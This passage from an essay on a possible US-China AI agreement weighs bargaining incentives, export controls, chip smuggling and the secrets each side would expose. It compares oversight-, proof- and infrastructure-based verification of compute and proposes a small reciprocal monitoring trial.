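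Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, argues that the political system in which the most capable AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use it for repression at home and military advantage abroad. Anthropic wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and says that engagement with China on safety is most likely to work when the United States is far ahead.

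This argument is mostly about what each government would do with powerful AI, not whether it would cheat on an agreement. Better monitoring therefore cannot address it, because even a perfectly verified pact would leave an autocracy with whatever AI the pact allowed.

The claim about engagement is a forecast, and the historical record is mixed. Libya gave up its weapons programmes when it was weak and under pressure. But Khrushchev refused intrusive inspection when the Soviet Union was far behind, while Gorbachev accepted it after the two sides had reached rough nuclear parity. If China were two years behind, it might be more eager for a deal but also more afraid of what inspectors would find.

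Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese AI companies, which tighter chip controls would slow down. It also has relatively few sales in China to lose, since it already restricts access to its models there. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it still earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips in China in its latest reported quarter. These interests are a reason to check both companies' factual claims carefully, but they don't show which company is right about China.

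China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both replies appear in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The ministry and the newspaper objected to containment but did not say whether China would accept inspection. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, said there was a growing need to cooperate on AI.

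### What China would get from a deal

Beijing's complaint points to a difficulty in Amodei's plan, which would require China to slow down while the United States kept the controls that hold China back. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a mutual deal.

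Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values an open race at 3 and a pact that keeps it behind at 2. It would refuse the pact even if monitoring were perfect. The pact would become the better choice for China if the United States could slow it enough to lower the value of racing to 1, or offered better terms, such as more chips, that raised the value of the pact to 4.

The threat works only if China believes the throttling will stop once it signs an agreement. Saddam Hussein stopped cooperating with inspectors after concluding that sanctions would continue either way, and Chinese leaders could likewise see no reason to cooperate if they expect export controls to stay in place whatever they agree to. They also saw the United States leave the nuclear deal with Iran while Iran was complying. Amodei could fairly reply that the United States can't take back chips it has sold, so it should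 keep the controls until verification works. A compromise would be to relax the controls in stages, each after a period of verified compliance.

The United States' bargaining power depends on its lead in computing power. Rhodium Group compares all the computing power in the United States with what Chinese firms can use at home and abroad. If Washington enforces its controls strictly, Rhodium Group projects that the American total will be 12 times the Chinese total in 2027 and between 5 and 17 times in 2030, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. Under a looser policy, it projects that the American total will be 7 times the Chinese total in 2027 and between 3 and 5 times in 2030.

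Export controls may also make verification harder. If they push China to rely on its own chips, less of its computing power will come from suppliers that the United States can monitor. China might also leave smuggled chips out of its declaration, even if it meant to respect every limit on AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to the Senate in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and declaring those chips could expose the smugglers and the companies that bought from them. The United States could reduce this problem by promising not to use the declaration to enforce export controls, though Congress might object.

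### What each side would have to open

Private companies own most large American data centres. Their main secrets are their models, code and training data, and the United States already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American AI systems. Companies would resist giving Chinese inspectors anything that could help China do this. They could also go to court. The 1998 American law on chemical weapons inspections requires officials to get a warrant if an owner refuses to let inspectors in, and an AI agreement would probably need a similar procedure.

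Verification could also expose American military secrets, because the Pentagon rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the intelligence agencies have their own data centres. Some of the sites a pact would have to cover are therefore in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone.

China's leaders could order a company such as Alibaba to admit inspectors more easily than an American president could order Microsoft to. But inspectors in China might also find systems that the party and the police use for censorship and surveillance. Anthropic says that Chinese state security agencies use facial recognition and communications surveillance in Xinjiang, and that the army has bought commercially developed AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. Because of its regime type, China has an additional secret, the computing power it uses for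 domestic repression. Its leaders might protect that secret even if it had no military value, because exposure could cause them trouble at home.

China's shortage of computing power gives it another reason for secrecy. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Washington could use a count of China's chips to judge how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. China has long made a similar argument for secrecy about its nuclear weapons.

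### Three approaches to verification

In their joint paper of 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification. Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on human inspectors, proof-based verification on cryptographic proof that a claim is true, and infrastructure-based verification on monitoring built into chips and data centres. The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust, since the H20 tracker lacked that shared trust.

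| Approach | Difficulty in the United States | Difficulty in China | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors could learn trade secrets, and companies could sue | Inspectors could see military, police or party work | Anthropic works with outside evaluators, but not on behalf of a rival government |
| Proof-based | Companies would have to trust that the proof does not leak the model | Officials would have to trust the chips that produce the proof, many of them American | Small pilots with friendly parties |
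| Infrastructure-based | Monitors would have to cover chips that now face no such checks | Monitors would have to cover Chinese-made and smuggled chips | Beijing objected to a one-sided tracker |

The difficulties in the table are forecasts, because neither government has had to respond to a detailed proposal for mutual monitoring.

Proof-based verification looks most promising at declared commercial sites, because it would reveal the least information. For the most sensitive military and police sites, governments might accept no more than a chip count, or a check that the site is too small to matter. Undeclared sites would remain a problem for all three approaches.

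Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese scholars, published a paper on verifying AI. The Chinese scholars' participation is evidence that experts in China can discuss the subject openly with foreigners, but not that their government agrees. The scientists who arranged the seismic stations in Kazakhstan succeeded because Gorbachev wanted them to. Shih and colleagues write that finding acceptable arrangements will require more testing and engagement with public authorities and industry.

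A small reciprocal trial would test each government's willingness to accept mutual monitoring much better than the H20 dispute does. Each country could choose one commercial data centre, fit it with monitors built by engineers from both countries, and send the same information to a joint office. Neither would have to reveal military sites or promise to slow down. Suppose a government that would accept mutual monitoring turned down such a trial 20 per cent of the time, and one that would reject it turned down the trial 80 per cent of the time. If an observer had put the chance that a government would reject mutual monitoring at 50 per cent, that government's refusal of the trial would raise the estimate to 80 per cent.
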